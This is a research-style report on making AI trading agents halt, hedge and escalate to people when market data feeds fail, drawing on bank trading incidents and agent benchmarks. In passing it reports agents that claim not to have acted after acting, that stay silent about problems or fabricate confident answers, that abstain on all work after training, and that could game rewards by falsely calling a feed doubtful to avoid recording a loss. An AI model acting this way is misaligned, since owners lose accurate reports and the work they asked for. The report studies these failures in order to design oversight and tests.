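The message should describe effects as well as actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 31 of them, approval prompts showed a command but not what it would do. A trading agent makes the same mistake if it asks for permission to "sell 300 at market" without mentioning that the sale may bring in $6,000 instead of $12,000.

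### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Escalating to a person doesn't necessarily make a decision safer. A Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge, but typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field. This created an order for 58 million units of an index, worth $444 billion.

A missing feed hid a trader's mistake, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The trader checked a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price, about $7,684. The price wasn't available, so the software used −1 instead, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

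The software then displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that 65 of these were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft warnings, including one that should have given the order's total value but instead reported that market data was missing. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through them. A final window gave the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

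Automatic controls stopped about $418 billion, or 94%, of the order at various stages. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million.

The firm's monitoring staff didn't help. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff called other desks and searched the news to find out why European shares were falling, while their own firm was selling them. Another team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

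The trader noticed the error because a separate risk system showed a fast-growing short position instead of the expected long one. The trader limited the loss only after seeing this figure, which didn't depend on the missing price. An agent's message to a person should likewise take its figures from a source that isn't in doubt. If no such source exists, the program should mark the figure as missing and block the order, because a placeholder such as −1 can produce a plausible but wrong answer.

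The FCA concluded that a hard block on the total value of the order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A technician at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, so that server still contained an obsolete function. Starting at 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error with this function, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

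After the market opened, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

As the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to the system that sent orders. The monitoring tool didn't display the limits and fell behind when volume was high. Technicians tried to diagnose the fault while the system kept trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

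Knight had staff in place and plenty of evidence of a fault, but no default action. The SEC found that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A rule that disconnected the system once the account passed its limit would have let them look for the cause without losing $10 million a minute.

Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data from a weekend exercise to produce automatic quotes on Monday morning. Knight changed that system, but it still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

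### Why most alerts are false

Even an accurate detector can overwhelm the person who reads its alerts. Suppose a program runs 100,000 checks a day, of which 10 involve real faults. It detects 99% of the faults and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the sound data:

true alerts = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alerts = 99,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100

Only about 10 of the 110 alerts, or 9%, are real. During a 6.5-hour trading day, an alert arrives about every three and a half minutes. If each takes two minutes to check, the person spends 3 hours and 40 minutes on them, mostly on false alarms.

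People who receive many false alarms tend to stop reading them carefully, which is called alarm fatigue. If the person ignores half of these alerts, they catch only about five of the ten faults. A less sensitive detector could then work better. If it detected 90% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, it would send nine true alerts and ten false ones, and someone who read all 19 would catch nine faults.

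Grouping related alerts also reduces the load. Citigroup's 284 alerts about large orders all came from the same mistake and arrived within six seconds. A single alert about $189 billion of sell orders would have been harder to overlook. But grouping can hide important information, as happened in the window with 711 warnings. A grouped alert needs to show the total amount at stake and list the most serious item first.

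Ranking alerts helps the person start with the one that matters most. An operator can score each alert by multiplying the chance that it is real by the possible loss. An alert with a 5% chance of being real and $6,000 at stake scores $300, so it ranks above one with a 50% chance and $100 at stake, which scores $50.

An earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, shows the cost of leaving this out. A client wanted the firm to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. The monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size or link related orders. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but didn't see the rejected sale until after the auction. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million, according to the PRA.

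Limits that block orders work even if nobody reads the alerts. They suit orders the firm would never send on purpose. After the 2022 incident, Citigroup added a $4 billion block on the total value of a group of orders and cut the limit for each stock from $2 billion to $250 million.

### Which decisions are worth a person's time

Robinhood's default setting asks the customer to approve every trade, which is practical for an agent that trades a few times a week. Breeden said in her June 2026 speech that relying on a person for every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic" across the financial system. The Bank of England and the FCA are exploring other forms of governance in their AI Consortium, a group of experts from finance, technology and academia.

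Prices can move while an agent waits for approval. If an owner takes three minutes to approve a sale of the $12,000 holding, its value typically changes by about $27 in a calm market. If the stock is falling by 1% a minute, the delay costs about $360. An agent that trades every second can't wait for approval.

Users who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop looking closely at them, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to a US government consultation, both called this approval fatigue a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued that agents should escalate only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

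Human approval stops some bad actions. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), agents asked for permission to act beyond their tasks. Participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of 238 such requests (40%) and stopped the rest.

A rough calculation shows when asking a person is worthwhile. Suppose the agent's planned action has a 10% chance of being a mistake, the person would stop 60% of mistakes, and each mistake would cost $6,000. The expected benefit of asking is 0.10 × 0.60 × $6,000, or $360. For a small order that could lose only $2, the benefit is 12 cents. In the falling stock example, a three-minute wait would cost $360, which cancels the benefit. The calculation also slightly overstates the benefit because it ignores good decisions the person might reject.

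The case for requiring human approval is strongest when a decision is rare and its effects last. Zhang and Li's AllPath agent reviews its trading each night and proposes changes to its own rules. For two and a half weeks, every change needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four changes and rejected two over disagreements about the market. Both rejected changes had passed every automatic check.

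Zhang and Li then let the agent apply its changes without approval for five weeks. It made 56 revisions, and the automatic checks rejected none. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, typically about eight days after the agent added them. One operator's opinions don't prove those rules were bad, but an unwanted rule could affect many trades in eight days. Six proposals in two and a half weeks are also few enough for a person to read properly.

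A retail owner could require approval before the agent borrows money, raises a hard limit, changes its strategy or sells a large holding in a market with few bids. Most small trades in a liquid stock don't need approval because they are cheap to reverse. The agent should never need approval to stop trading or cancel pending orders, since a delay could defeat the purpose.

### Whether language models know when to ask

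An agent can also escalate on its own judgement. Recent experiments have tested whether models ask for help or report faulty tools, but none has tested whether an agent alerts a person to a doubtful price on a live market feed.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured essential details in 300 coding and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated person for the missing details, but had to discover the gaps as they worked. With full information, the four models tested solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts, but they solved only 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask.

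Trinh and colleagues measured recall, the share of gaps an agent asked about, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had 61% recall and 54% precision. GPT-5.3-Codex had similar precision but only 14% recall, so it mostly guessed. An operator could apply both measures to a trading agent's escalations to track missed faults and false alarms.

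Agents seem to have particular trouble deciding whether to proceed when evidence conflicts. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, where the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. On average, models handled both tasks correctly in 28% of pairs with conflicting evidence and about 56% of pairs with a failed tool. The best model averaged 59.5% across all categories.

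In 18% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it took no harmful action but didn't tell the user about the problem. A trading agent that halts this way leaves its owner unaware of an open position. In about 3% of the runs, the agent acted and then said it had not.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared how six models handled obvious and subtle faults across 24 tasks, some of which used a simulated trading interface. The test harness introduced one fault per run, such as an error message or a number changed by 20–60%. Agents noticed 91.3% of explicit errors but only 58.8% of plausible wrong values. They also reported problems in 26.8% of cases with no introduced fault, although the simulated tools sometimes produced genuine errors.

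At those last two rates, a model running the 100,000 daily checks above would send about six true alerts and nearly 27,000 false ones. Asking agents to check each result didn't improve detection.

A price history with missing ticks may be more dangerous to an agent than a feed that returns an error. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, ran four agents through 2,100 tests with faulty tools. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer. One agent that received only half the rows reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a tool denied access outright, 15.3% of runs ended in a confident wrong answer, and most of the rest reported a failure.

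Detecting a fault doesn't guarantee a good response. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, tested seven models with database services that returned plausible but wrong counts. Ordinary code checked each count, for example by testing whether the number of records that met a condition plus the number that didn't equalled the total.

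| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% |
| The model receives a warning | 70.1% |
| The model receives a warning and may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Code withholds the doubtful value | 1.7% |

The warning alone had little effect, much like the warnings at Citigroup. Allowing models to give no answer helped a lot on average, but the share of wrong answers ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. Withholding the value worked for every model and reduced wrong answers from 70.2% to 0.5% in three newer, stronger models. The main drawback is that agents usually gave no answer when there was a fault. For a trading agent, that would mean more halts and more messages to its owner.

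Ordinary code should start most escalations and fill in the prices, times and holdings from its own records. If the model wrote those figures, it could copy the faulty data into the message. The model can still search for news, explain what it found and request help when no automatic trigger has fired. Code should rank those requests with all the other alerts.

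## Training agents to halt, hedge and escalate

An operator has to decide which parts of halting, hedging and escalating to fix in code and which to leave to a trained model.

### What to fix in code and what to train

A sensible design uses code for responses that must be fast or that a mistaken model must not be able to undo, and uses the model for questions that require interpreting the evidence.

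| Decision | Code or model | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new orders when a quote is too old or sources disagree | Code | The check is simple, and a model may take minutes |
| Cap positions and losses | Code | A model with false prices shouldn't be able to raise its own limits |
| Judge whether a report explains a price move | Model | The answer depends on the wording and origin of the report |
| Choose which source to check next | Model | The most useful source varies from case to case |
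| Propose a hedge | Model, within limits set in code | The right hedge depends on the news, but a false price can make it far too large |
| Ask a person when no rule has fired | Model | Nobody can list every fault in advance |

The main argument for fixed rules is that trained models can fail abruptly. In one experiment, researchers made an invisible change to a picture of a panda, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. In a Bank of England speech, *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) asked whether a tiny price change could likewise turn a trading model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". He wanted trading algorithms to have internal stop limits and human oversight, including a kill switch. He thought it less dangerous to use deep learning only to find trading signals, and to trade on them with more predictable algorithms.

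Fixed rules have weaknesses too. They catch only the faults that someone thought of, so an age check can miss a price stuck at its floor. They can also make agents act alike. Hall warned that similar stop-loss practices can produce correlated selling, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

The model can estimate the probability that a feed is faulty, and code can decide what the agent does at each probability. The model can then use evidence that no rule anticipated, and the operator can change the threshold without retraining. But the estimate may be badly wrong, so the code should still halt the agent when its own checks fail, even if the model is confident that the feed is sound.

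### A training set-up step by step

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually favours the actions that earn more. To train a trading agent this way, the trainer needs a market in which the faults are known:

1. Replay recorded prices or simulate a market.
2. Keep the true market separate from the feed the agent sees. If the true bid is $39.98 and the feed shows $20, a sale should fill at $39.98.
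3. Inject bad ticks, frozen quotes, late data and conflicts between sources at recorded times, varying their size and length.
4. Mix in real crashes with a sound feed, and some crashes during which the feed also fails. Otherwise the agent may learn that every large fall is an error.
5. Let the agent trade, halt, hedge or ask. A simulated person should answer after a realistic delay, and sometimes wrongly or not at all.
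6. Calculate the reward from true prices.

Replay gives realistic prices, but the recorded traders can't react to the agent's orders. *Consistent time travel for realistic interactions with historical data* (2024) reduces this problem by jumping to another moment in the data that matches the result of the agent's action. Market-making agents trained and tested this way earned more than agents that used ordinary replay, though they earned much less on data they hadn't trained on. *Adaptive Agents and Data Quality in Agent-Based Financial Markets* (2023) trained a trader in a simulated market, where the other traders are programs that can react to its orders, though such a market is only as realistic as those programs.

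The closest published example of the third step comes mainly from customer service. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) injected nine kinds of fault into the tools of language-model agents. Six caused a visible problem, such as a timeout, while the other three made the tools silently return partial, stale or incorrect data.

Each training task also had a planned solution. In some tasks the agent could succeed by retrying, in others it had to switch to another tool, and in the rest it could only escalate. A trading version could match these with an odd tick that the next quote corrects, a frozen feed with a working backup, and a failure of every source.

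The table shows how often a small Qwen model, when faults occurred, completed retail tasks it hadn't trained on. The "memory" is text that lists substitute tools, recovery rules and past success rates.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| With reinforcement learning | 26.4% |
| With the memory | 36.9% |
| With both | 40.8% |

The memory helped more than the training, so an operator might first give an agent a record of its feed's past faults and the available backups. The experiment doesn't show that training taught the model when to stop. Chen and colleagues gave no reward for correct escalation, because they feared this would encourage the model to give up early, and their test scores cover only solvable tasks.

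A trainer can also give the agent examples of recovery to copy. *PALADIN* (2025) injected failures into records of agents using tools, cut each record off at the failure, and had GPT-5 write the recovery steps. A trading agent's steps might be to request a second quote, cancel a pending bid and notify the owner.

### A reward table

The next table uses the earlier example of a trade that gains $200 if the data are right and loses $5,000 if they are wrong. Each reward is relative to the best response to that feed, so a needless halt costs the $200 the trade would have gained. Asking costs $60 of a person's time, and we assume for now that the person always answers promptly and correctly.

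| Response | Sound feed | Faulty feed |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | $0 | −$5,000 |
| Halt | −$200 | $0 |
| Ask | −$60 | −$60 |

If the chance of a fault is p, the expected cost is 5,000p for continuing, 200(1 − p) for halting and 60 for asking. The agent should therefore continue when p is below 1.2%, ask when p is between 1.2% and 70%, and halt when p is above 70%.

These boundaries move if the trainer changes the penalty for a needless halt. Suppose the agent's evidence never puts the chance of a fault below 0.5% or above 90%. The best responses are then:

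| Penalty for a needless halt | 0.5% chance of a fault | 10% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| $200 | Continue | Ask | Halt |
| $50,000 | Continue | Ask | Ask |
| $50,000, with nobody to ask | Continue | Continue | Continue |

With a $20 penalty, the agent learns to halt every time, because even at a 0.5% chance of a fault, halting costs $19.90 on average and continuing costs $25. It never halts if the penalty is $50,000, since halting costs $5,000 on average even when a fault is 90% likely, compared with $4,500 for continuing.

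The simulated person used in training also has to make mistakes, because an agent trained with a perfect one would ask far too often. If the person catches only 60% of faults, asking costs 60 + 2,000p and is the best response only when p is between 2% and 6.4%.

A hedge doesn't fit in the table because its result depends on where prices go next. An agent rewarded only for average profit would have little reason to hedge, since a fairly priced hedge earns nothing on average and costs the spread. The reward therefore needs a penalty for large losses or variance, with both the holding and the hedge valued at true prices.

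### Reject rules and learning to defer

The boundary between continuing and halting is an example of Chow's reject rule, published in 1970 for systems that can decline to classify an input. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, state it for a score of +1 for a correct answer, −λ (lambda) for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being correct is q, answering earns q − λ(1 − q) on average. This is positive when

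q > λ / (1 + λ)

In the trading example, λ is 5,000/200, or 25. The agent should trade only if the data are at least 96.2% likely to be right, which is equivalent to the earlier rule of halting when they are more than 3.8% likely to be wrong.

Some training methods use a much lower threshold. *TruthRL* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an uncertain one and −1 for a wrong one. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this makes answering worthwhile whenever the chance of being correct is above 50%. A trading agent with that reward would act on data with a 49% chance of being wrong. During training, *TIAR* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining according to how often the model's attempts succeed.

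Chow's rule treats every rejection alike, but a person may be good at some decisions and bad at others. Learning to defer trains a system to account for this. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) describes an early training method that produced a system that never deferred. The classifier's error on its training data fell to zero while the expert's stayed the same, so deferring could not reduce the error. A trading agent could also learn never to defer if it memorized a small set of replayed crashes.

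Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, train a system to choose both an expert and what information to send them, allowing for the cost of each. A trading agent could use this to decide whether its owner needs to see the order book or a company filing. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent keeps updating its estimate of its chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that seems worthwhile. In simulations, the method failed when those estimates were poorly calibrated, meaning that they didn't match how often the agent succeeded.

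### Training language models to abstain

A prompt may not be enough to make a model cautious. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that wrong answers carried penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, and more than 10% of their answers were wrong.

Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a small model on logic puzzles with different values of the penalty λ. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. Values from 1 to 5 reduced wrong answers to below 2%, but at 20 the model abstained on every puzzle. On harder mathematics problems, training a larger model with a penalty of 10 reduced its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, and the model abstained about 34% of the time.

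The trading example needs a penalty of 25, which is higher than the one that made the model always abstain. A trainer therefore can't assume that an agent will learn the best threshold just because the penalty is correct. A trading agent might not always abstain, since a sound feed is right far more often than a small model solving difficult puzzles.

Che and colleagues explain how training can make a model stop answering questions it can get right. They trained language models on a mix of easy and hard questions in which answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the typical chance of answering an easy question fell from nearly 100% to below 1%. When forced to answer those questions, the smaller model was still right at least 94% of the time. The drop didn't happen when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions.

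A model that has almost stopped answering gets stuck because the training update contains a factor of a(1 − a), where a is the chance that the model answers. The factor is 0.25 when a is 50% but about 0.008 when a is 0.8%. It equally weakens the reward for answering again and the standard term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour. A larger model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

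A trading agent could easily meet the same conditions. If a bad trade costs 25 times what a good one earns, trading every time loses money once faults make up more than 3.8% of the training cases. A trainer who makes half the cases faulty could teach the agent to halt on sound feeds too.

To prevent this, Che and colleagues make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence c. The confidence earns

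1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that reports 90% earns 0.99 if it is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, and its average score is highest when it reports its true chance of being right. The model also gets a separate reward for correct answers. Code applies the threshold only after training.

In a single run, the larger model answered 98% of questions with this method, and 94% of those answers were correct. A trading model could be trained to output the chance of a feed fault, since the trainer knows when each fault occurred. Nobody seems to have tested this on a live or simulated feed. Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state, which customers using a commercial model through an API usually can't access.

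Other results favour separating the estimate from the action. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning with a separately trained selector that decides whether to show a model's answer. On one set of trivia questions, the selector showed answers to 30.9%, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A simpler confidence filter showed answers to 20.2%, and 23.0% of those were wrong. The changes tested in reinforcement learning gave no consistent improvement. Training the selector three times took 1.9 hours, against 23.7 hours for the 12 reinforcement-learning runs. On a second set of questions, however, the selector scored worse than always abstaining.

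Terven and colleagues suggest one reason reinforcement learning struggled. Their method compares several responses to the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher penalty lowers all the scores equally, so the model learns nothing about abstaining. An agent that never tries halting has the same problem, so training has to include some forced halts.

A model can learn to use probabilities to decide when to escalate more easily than it can learn to estimate them. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) trained a Qwen model on worked examples that compared the cost of an error with the cost of asking. When the prompt stated how accurate its prediction was likely to be, the model made the right choice almost every time, even on a type of task it hadn't trained on. Without that figure, it made one up and chose correctly about 84% of the time. Code could give a trading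 agent a comparable figure, such as how often similar ticks from the same feed had turned out to be false.

### Trading agents trained on corrupted data

Searches of research preprints found no trading agent trained on bad ticks, frozen quotes or conflicting sources, though a trading firm could have built one without publishing it. Yan and colleagues tested agents with false data but didn't train them on it.

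General methods for handling unreliable observations are older. Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that training on deliberately corrupted observations was ineffective for many tasks. They did better by also penalizing the agent for changing its actions when its inputs changed slightly. This might help with slightly noisy prices, but it wouldn't enable an agent to determine whether a fall from $40 to $20 was real.

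In the nearest trading example, *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simulated market while an opposing program changed the economic data to make the agent lose money. Official economic statistics are a little like a stale feed because they appear slowly and may not match current conditions. In tests on prices from 2021 to 2024, the agent earned 12.3% a year on the S&P 500 fund SPY, compared with 7.2% for a version trained with random changes.

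That agent could buy, sell short or close its position, but it couldn't halt or ask for help. Xia and colleagues also tested a method in which the opponent added noise directly to the agent's inputs. This agent earned less than the same kind of agent without the noise on five of nine funds, and they described it as overly conservative.

Research on market-making agents has mostly varied market conditions rather than the data feed. *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that training against an opponent helped when test conditions differed from training, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) found a similar benefit. Delays have received more attention than other feed problems. *Resolving Latency and Inventory Risk in Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that chooses how long to leave an order open,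 as well as its price and size, to allow for late data and slow orders.

### Rare faults

If one check in 1,000 involves a fault, a training run with 10,000 checks contains only about ten faults. The trainer can put faults in half the checks, but the model will then overestimate the chance of a fault on the live feed.

The trainer can correct this by adjusting the odds. Suppose the model outputs a 90% probability of a fault, or odds of 9 to 1. If faults and sound cases were equally common in training, but the live feed has one fault for every 999 sound cases, the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The agent should therefore continue with the trade in the earlier example, although it would have halted based on the uncorrected figure.

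This correction is standard in statistics, but no one seems to have published a test of it on a trading agent. It also depends on faults looking the same in training as they do live.

Too many injected faults can also disrupt training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) reports that agents tolerated mild disruption but learned more slowly and less stably at a 10% tool failure rate. Chen and colleagues used a far higher rate, but capped the number of random faults in each task and introduced harder cases in five stages. Training for a trading agent could start with a few obvious faults and move on to subtle ones.

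### Simulated faults that differ from real ones

An agent may learn patterns specific to the program that generates its training faults. For example, if every simulated price freeze lasts exactly 30 seconds, the agent may trust any price that has been frozen for longer. *Market Making with Deep Reinforcement Learning from Limit Order Books* (2023) describes a related effect, in which an agent did better when delays were close to the time horizon used in its early training.

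The usual remedy, domain randomization, varies training conditions widely so that real conditions are more likely to fall within their range. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small language model that used software tools. The model was trained on misleading descriptions, duplicate tools and misspelled requests, but never on failures while a tool was running. Such failures lowered accuracy by 31.5 percentage points in a model trained on clean data and by 23.1 points after the varied training, a drop about 27% smaller.

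The improvement seems to have come from the model giving up less often and retrying more. Repeating a request for a quote is harmless, but repeating an order can double a position, so a trading simulator should penalize duplicate orders. An operator could also replay faults recorded from the agent's own feed, which would be more realistic than invented ones but probably too few to train on alone. No published work appears to test either step on trading agents.

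### Halting to avoid booking a loss

An agent might also halt because halting improves its score. Suppose it bought 300 shares at $42 and they are now worth $40. If the reward counts only completed sales, selling records a $600 loss that halting avoids. The agent could learn to report the feed as doubtful whenever a sale would record a loss.

The trainer can remove this incentive by valuing the holding at every step, including during a halt. The $600 loss then counts as soon as the price falls, whether or not the agent sells. The trainer must use the true market price, because a false $20 tick would otherwise penalize the agent for a loss that never happened. Xia and colleagues already base their reward on changes in the account's total value, but their agent can't halt, so they couldn't test whether this removes the incentive.

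Giving halts a reward of zero may discourage an agent from halting. In *Optimizing Market Making using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent rarely chose to hold an asset, possibly because holding earned no reward.

A second safeguard is to hide the purchase price from the model that estimates the chance of a fault. The purchase price is unrelated to whether the feed is working, so the estimate loses no useful evidence. The model that proposes trades can still use the price, for example to calculate tax. This safeguard also seems to be untested, and it would fail if the fault-estimating model could get the purchase price from the account's order history.

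## Testing behaviour on faulty feeds

An agent that sends no orders after a false tick may have recognized the fault, or it may hardly ever trade. To tell the difference, a tester has to know what the feed showed, what the market was really doing and when each order left the program. The tester can then separate five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| Ignoring a fault | Orders based on false data keep leaving |
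| Halting correctly | Orders stop soon after the fault begins and can restart soon after it ends |
| Halting needlessly | Orders stop while the feed is sound and no shock is under way |
| Resuming too soon | Orders restart while the feed is still wrong |
| Resuming too late | Orders stay blocked long after the feed has passed every check |

The agent's total return can't separate them. An agent that sells on a false tick just before a real fall will look skilful.

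### What to measure

Time to halt runs from the arrival of the first bad data until no new order can leave. The clock should keep running after the model writes that it will halt, because an order it approved earlier may still be on its way. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) likewise judges a decision when the agent carries it out, not when the model answers. Time to resume starts when the feed passes all its checks, so a negative figure means the agent resumed too soon.

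The tester should measure false halts per hour only over hours with a sound feed and no shock. They should also record the share of time lost, since six one-minute halts usually cost less than one that lasts all afternoon. Halts during real crashes should be counted separately, because some of them save money.

To measure the loss from a fault, the tester can run a copy of the agent on the true feed, with an identical account and instructions, and compare the two accounts at true prices. If the copy ends with $11,950 and the agent with $11,400, the fault cost $550 in that run.

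One pair of runs isn't enough, because a language model can act differently each time it does the same task. In Kraishan's tests, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Against that baseline, only one of the four faults, removing a tool, clearly made agents less likely to reach the right state. A comparison with a single clean run would have made the other three look harmful too. If final account values have a standard deviation of $200 across runs, a tester needs about 128 independent pairs to estimate the average loss to within $50.

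The tester can also separate stale data from bad reasoning by looking up what was true when the agent retrieved its data, as *ChurnBench* (2026) does. Suppose an agent values 300 shares at $12,000 after the price has fallen to $36. If the price was $40 when the agent retrieved the quote, the data was stale. If the price was already $36 and the feed reported it correctly, the model made the mistake.

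Tests of escalation should measure recall and precision, as HiL-Bench does, but they should also check whether each message arrived in time and contained the right figures. Suppose an agent needed to ask a person in 20 cases. It asked in 15 of them, 12 of those messages arrived before the deadline, and nine of the 12 had the right price and position. Its recall is 75%, but the person received a usable message in only 45% of the cases.

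### A grid of matched cases

An agent may handle a false tick well in a quiet market and badly when it has just sold short. A test grid therefore needs to cross the fault with the agent's position and the state of the market:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Fault type | False tick, frozen quotes, delayed feed, missing ticks, conflicting sources, false report |
| Size of the error | 1%, 10%, 50% |
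| Duration | A few seconds, one minute, one hour |
| Position | None, long, short, one leg of a hedge |
| Market state | Calm, falling fast, thin overnight trading |

For a frozen feed, the size of the fault is how far the true price moves while the quote stays the same. It also helps to record whether querying the feed again can fix the fault, as *ReliabilityBench* (2026) does.

This grid has 648 cells, or 1,296 if each has a matched case in which the data is correct. Running all 1,296 cases 300 times each, one run at a time, would take about three years at four minutes per decision, even with only one decision per run. An operator could start with a few dozen cells chosen so that every pair of values appears at least once, then add the cells with the largest possible losses.

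The effect of a faulty feed also depends on what the agent was about to do. Wang and Saxena (2026) found in *Fake News, Real Crashes* that a fake panel of technical indicators changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent was about to hold, but 12% of the time when it was about to buy.

In a matched case, the main feed shows the same price move as in the faulty case, but the move is real. Without such cases, an agent that halts at every surprise would get a perfect score. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) uses the same principle to test a trading agent's permissions. Each test pairs a valid action that must go ahead with a changed one that the program must block, and the system passed all 250 cases.

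Tests that use false reports also need matching true ones. Wang and Saxena point out that the text alone doesn't distinguish a fabricated report from a true one of the same form. They want testers to compare defences at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning the share of true reports that a defence wrongly rejects, because otherwise a filter that rejects all news would score best.

The test data also must not reveal which inputs are faulty. If every false tick lacked a trade size, for example, an agent could use that to spot them. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that removing a label that identified old facts lowered the accuracy of baseline systems by up to 14 points. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, one model never changed its decision when a marker flagged the fake content, but changed it 46% of the time when the same content was mixed into the feed.

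Tests that give each tool request its own chance of a fault put careful agents at a disadvantage, because an agent that checks several sources is likely to meet more faults. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults this way. It tests seven kinds, including stale and contradictory data, and uses the same random seeds for every method, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove this disadvantage. At a fault rate of 10% per request, an agent that makes ten requests has a 65% chance of meeting at least one fault. A feed test can avoid this by starting each fault at a set time, whatever the agent requests.

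### One cell worked through

In one test case, the feed falsely shows a 50% price drop for one minute during thin overnight trading. The agent holds 300 shares worth $40 each, and its owner has told it to sell if the price really falls by more than 30%. At 4:42 a.m. the feed shows $20.

In the faulty version, the true price is still about $40 and the feed recovers at 4:43. There are few orders in the book, so selling 300 shares would bring an average of $38 a share and buying them back would cost $41 a share. In the real version, the shares do trade at $20. They reach $19.50 five minutes later and $18 by 9:30.

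An agent with perfect data would keep its shares in the faulty version and sell at $20 in the real one. These are the losses of other agents compared with it:

| What the agent does | Loss if the tick is false | Loss if the fall is real |
|---|---|---|
| Sells at the first tick | $900 | $0 |
| Halts, checks a second venue, waits five minutes and sells if the fall persists | $0 | $150 |
| Halts and asks the owner, who answers at 9:30 | $0 | $600 |
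| Never trades | $0 | $600 |

A test with only the false tick would give three of these agents a perfect score. Even with both versions, the agent that asked its owner and the one that never trades have the same loss, so the tester also needs the record of messages to tell them apart.

Selling at the first tick loses less on average than waiting five minutes only if fewer than 14% of such ticks are false. If 90% are false, selling at once loses $810 on average and waiting loses $15. The operator therefore needs to know what share of such ticks are false on the live feed before combining the two columns.

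The first tick is identical in both versions, so the agent can't yet know which one it is in. It should stop new orders in both, and the tester should judge what the agent does once the second venue's price arrives. If the halt depended on a model that takes 240 seconds, the halt would come three minutes after the false price had gone.

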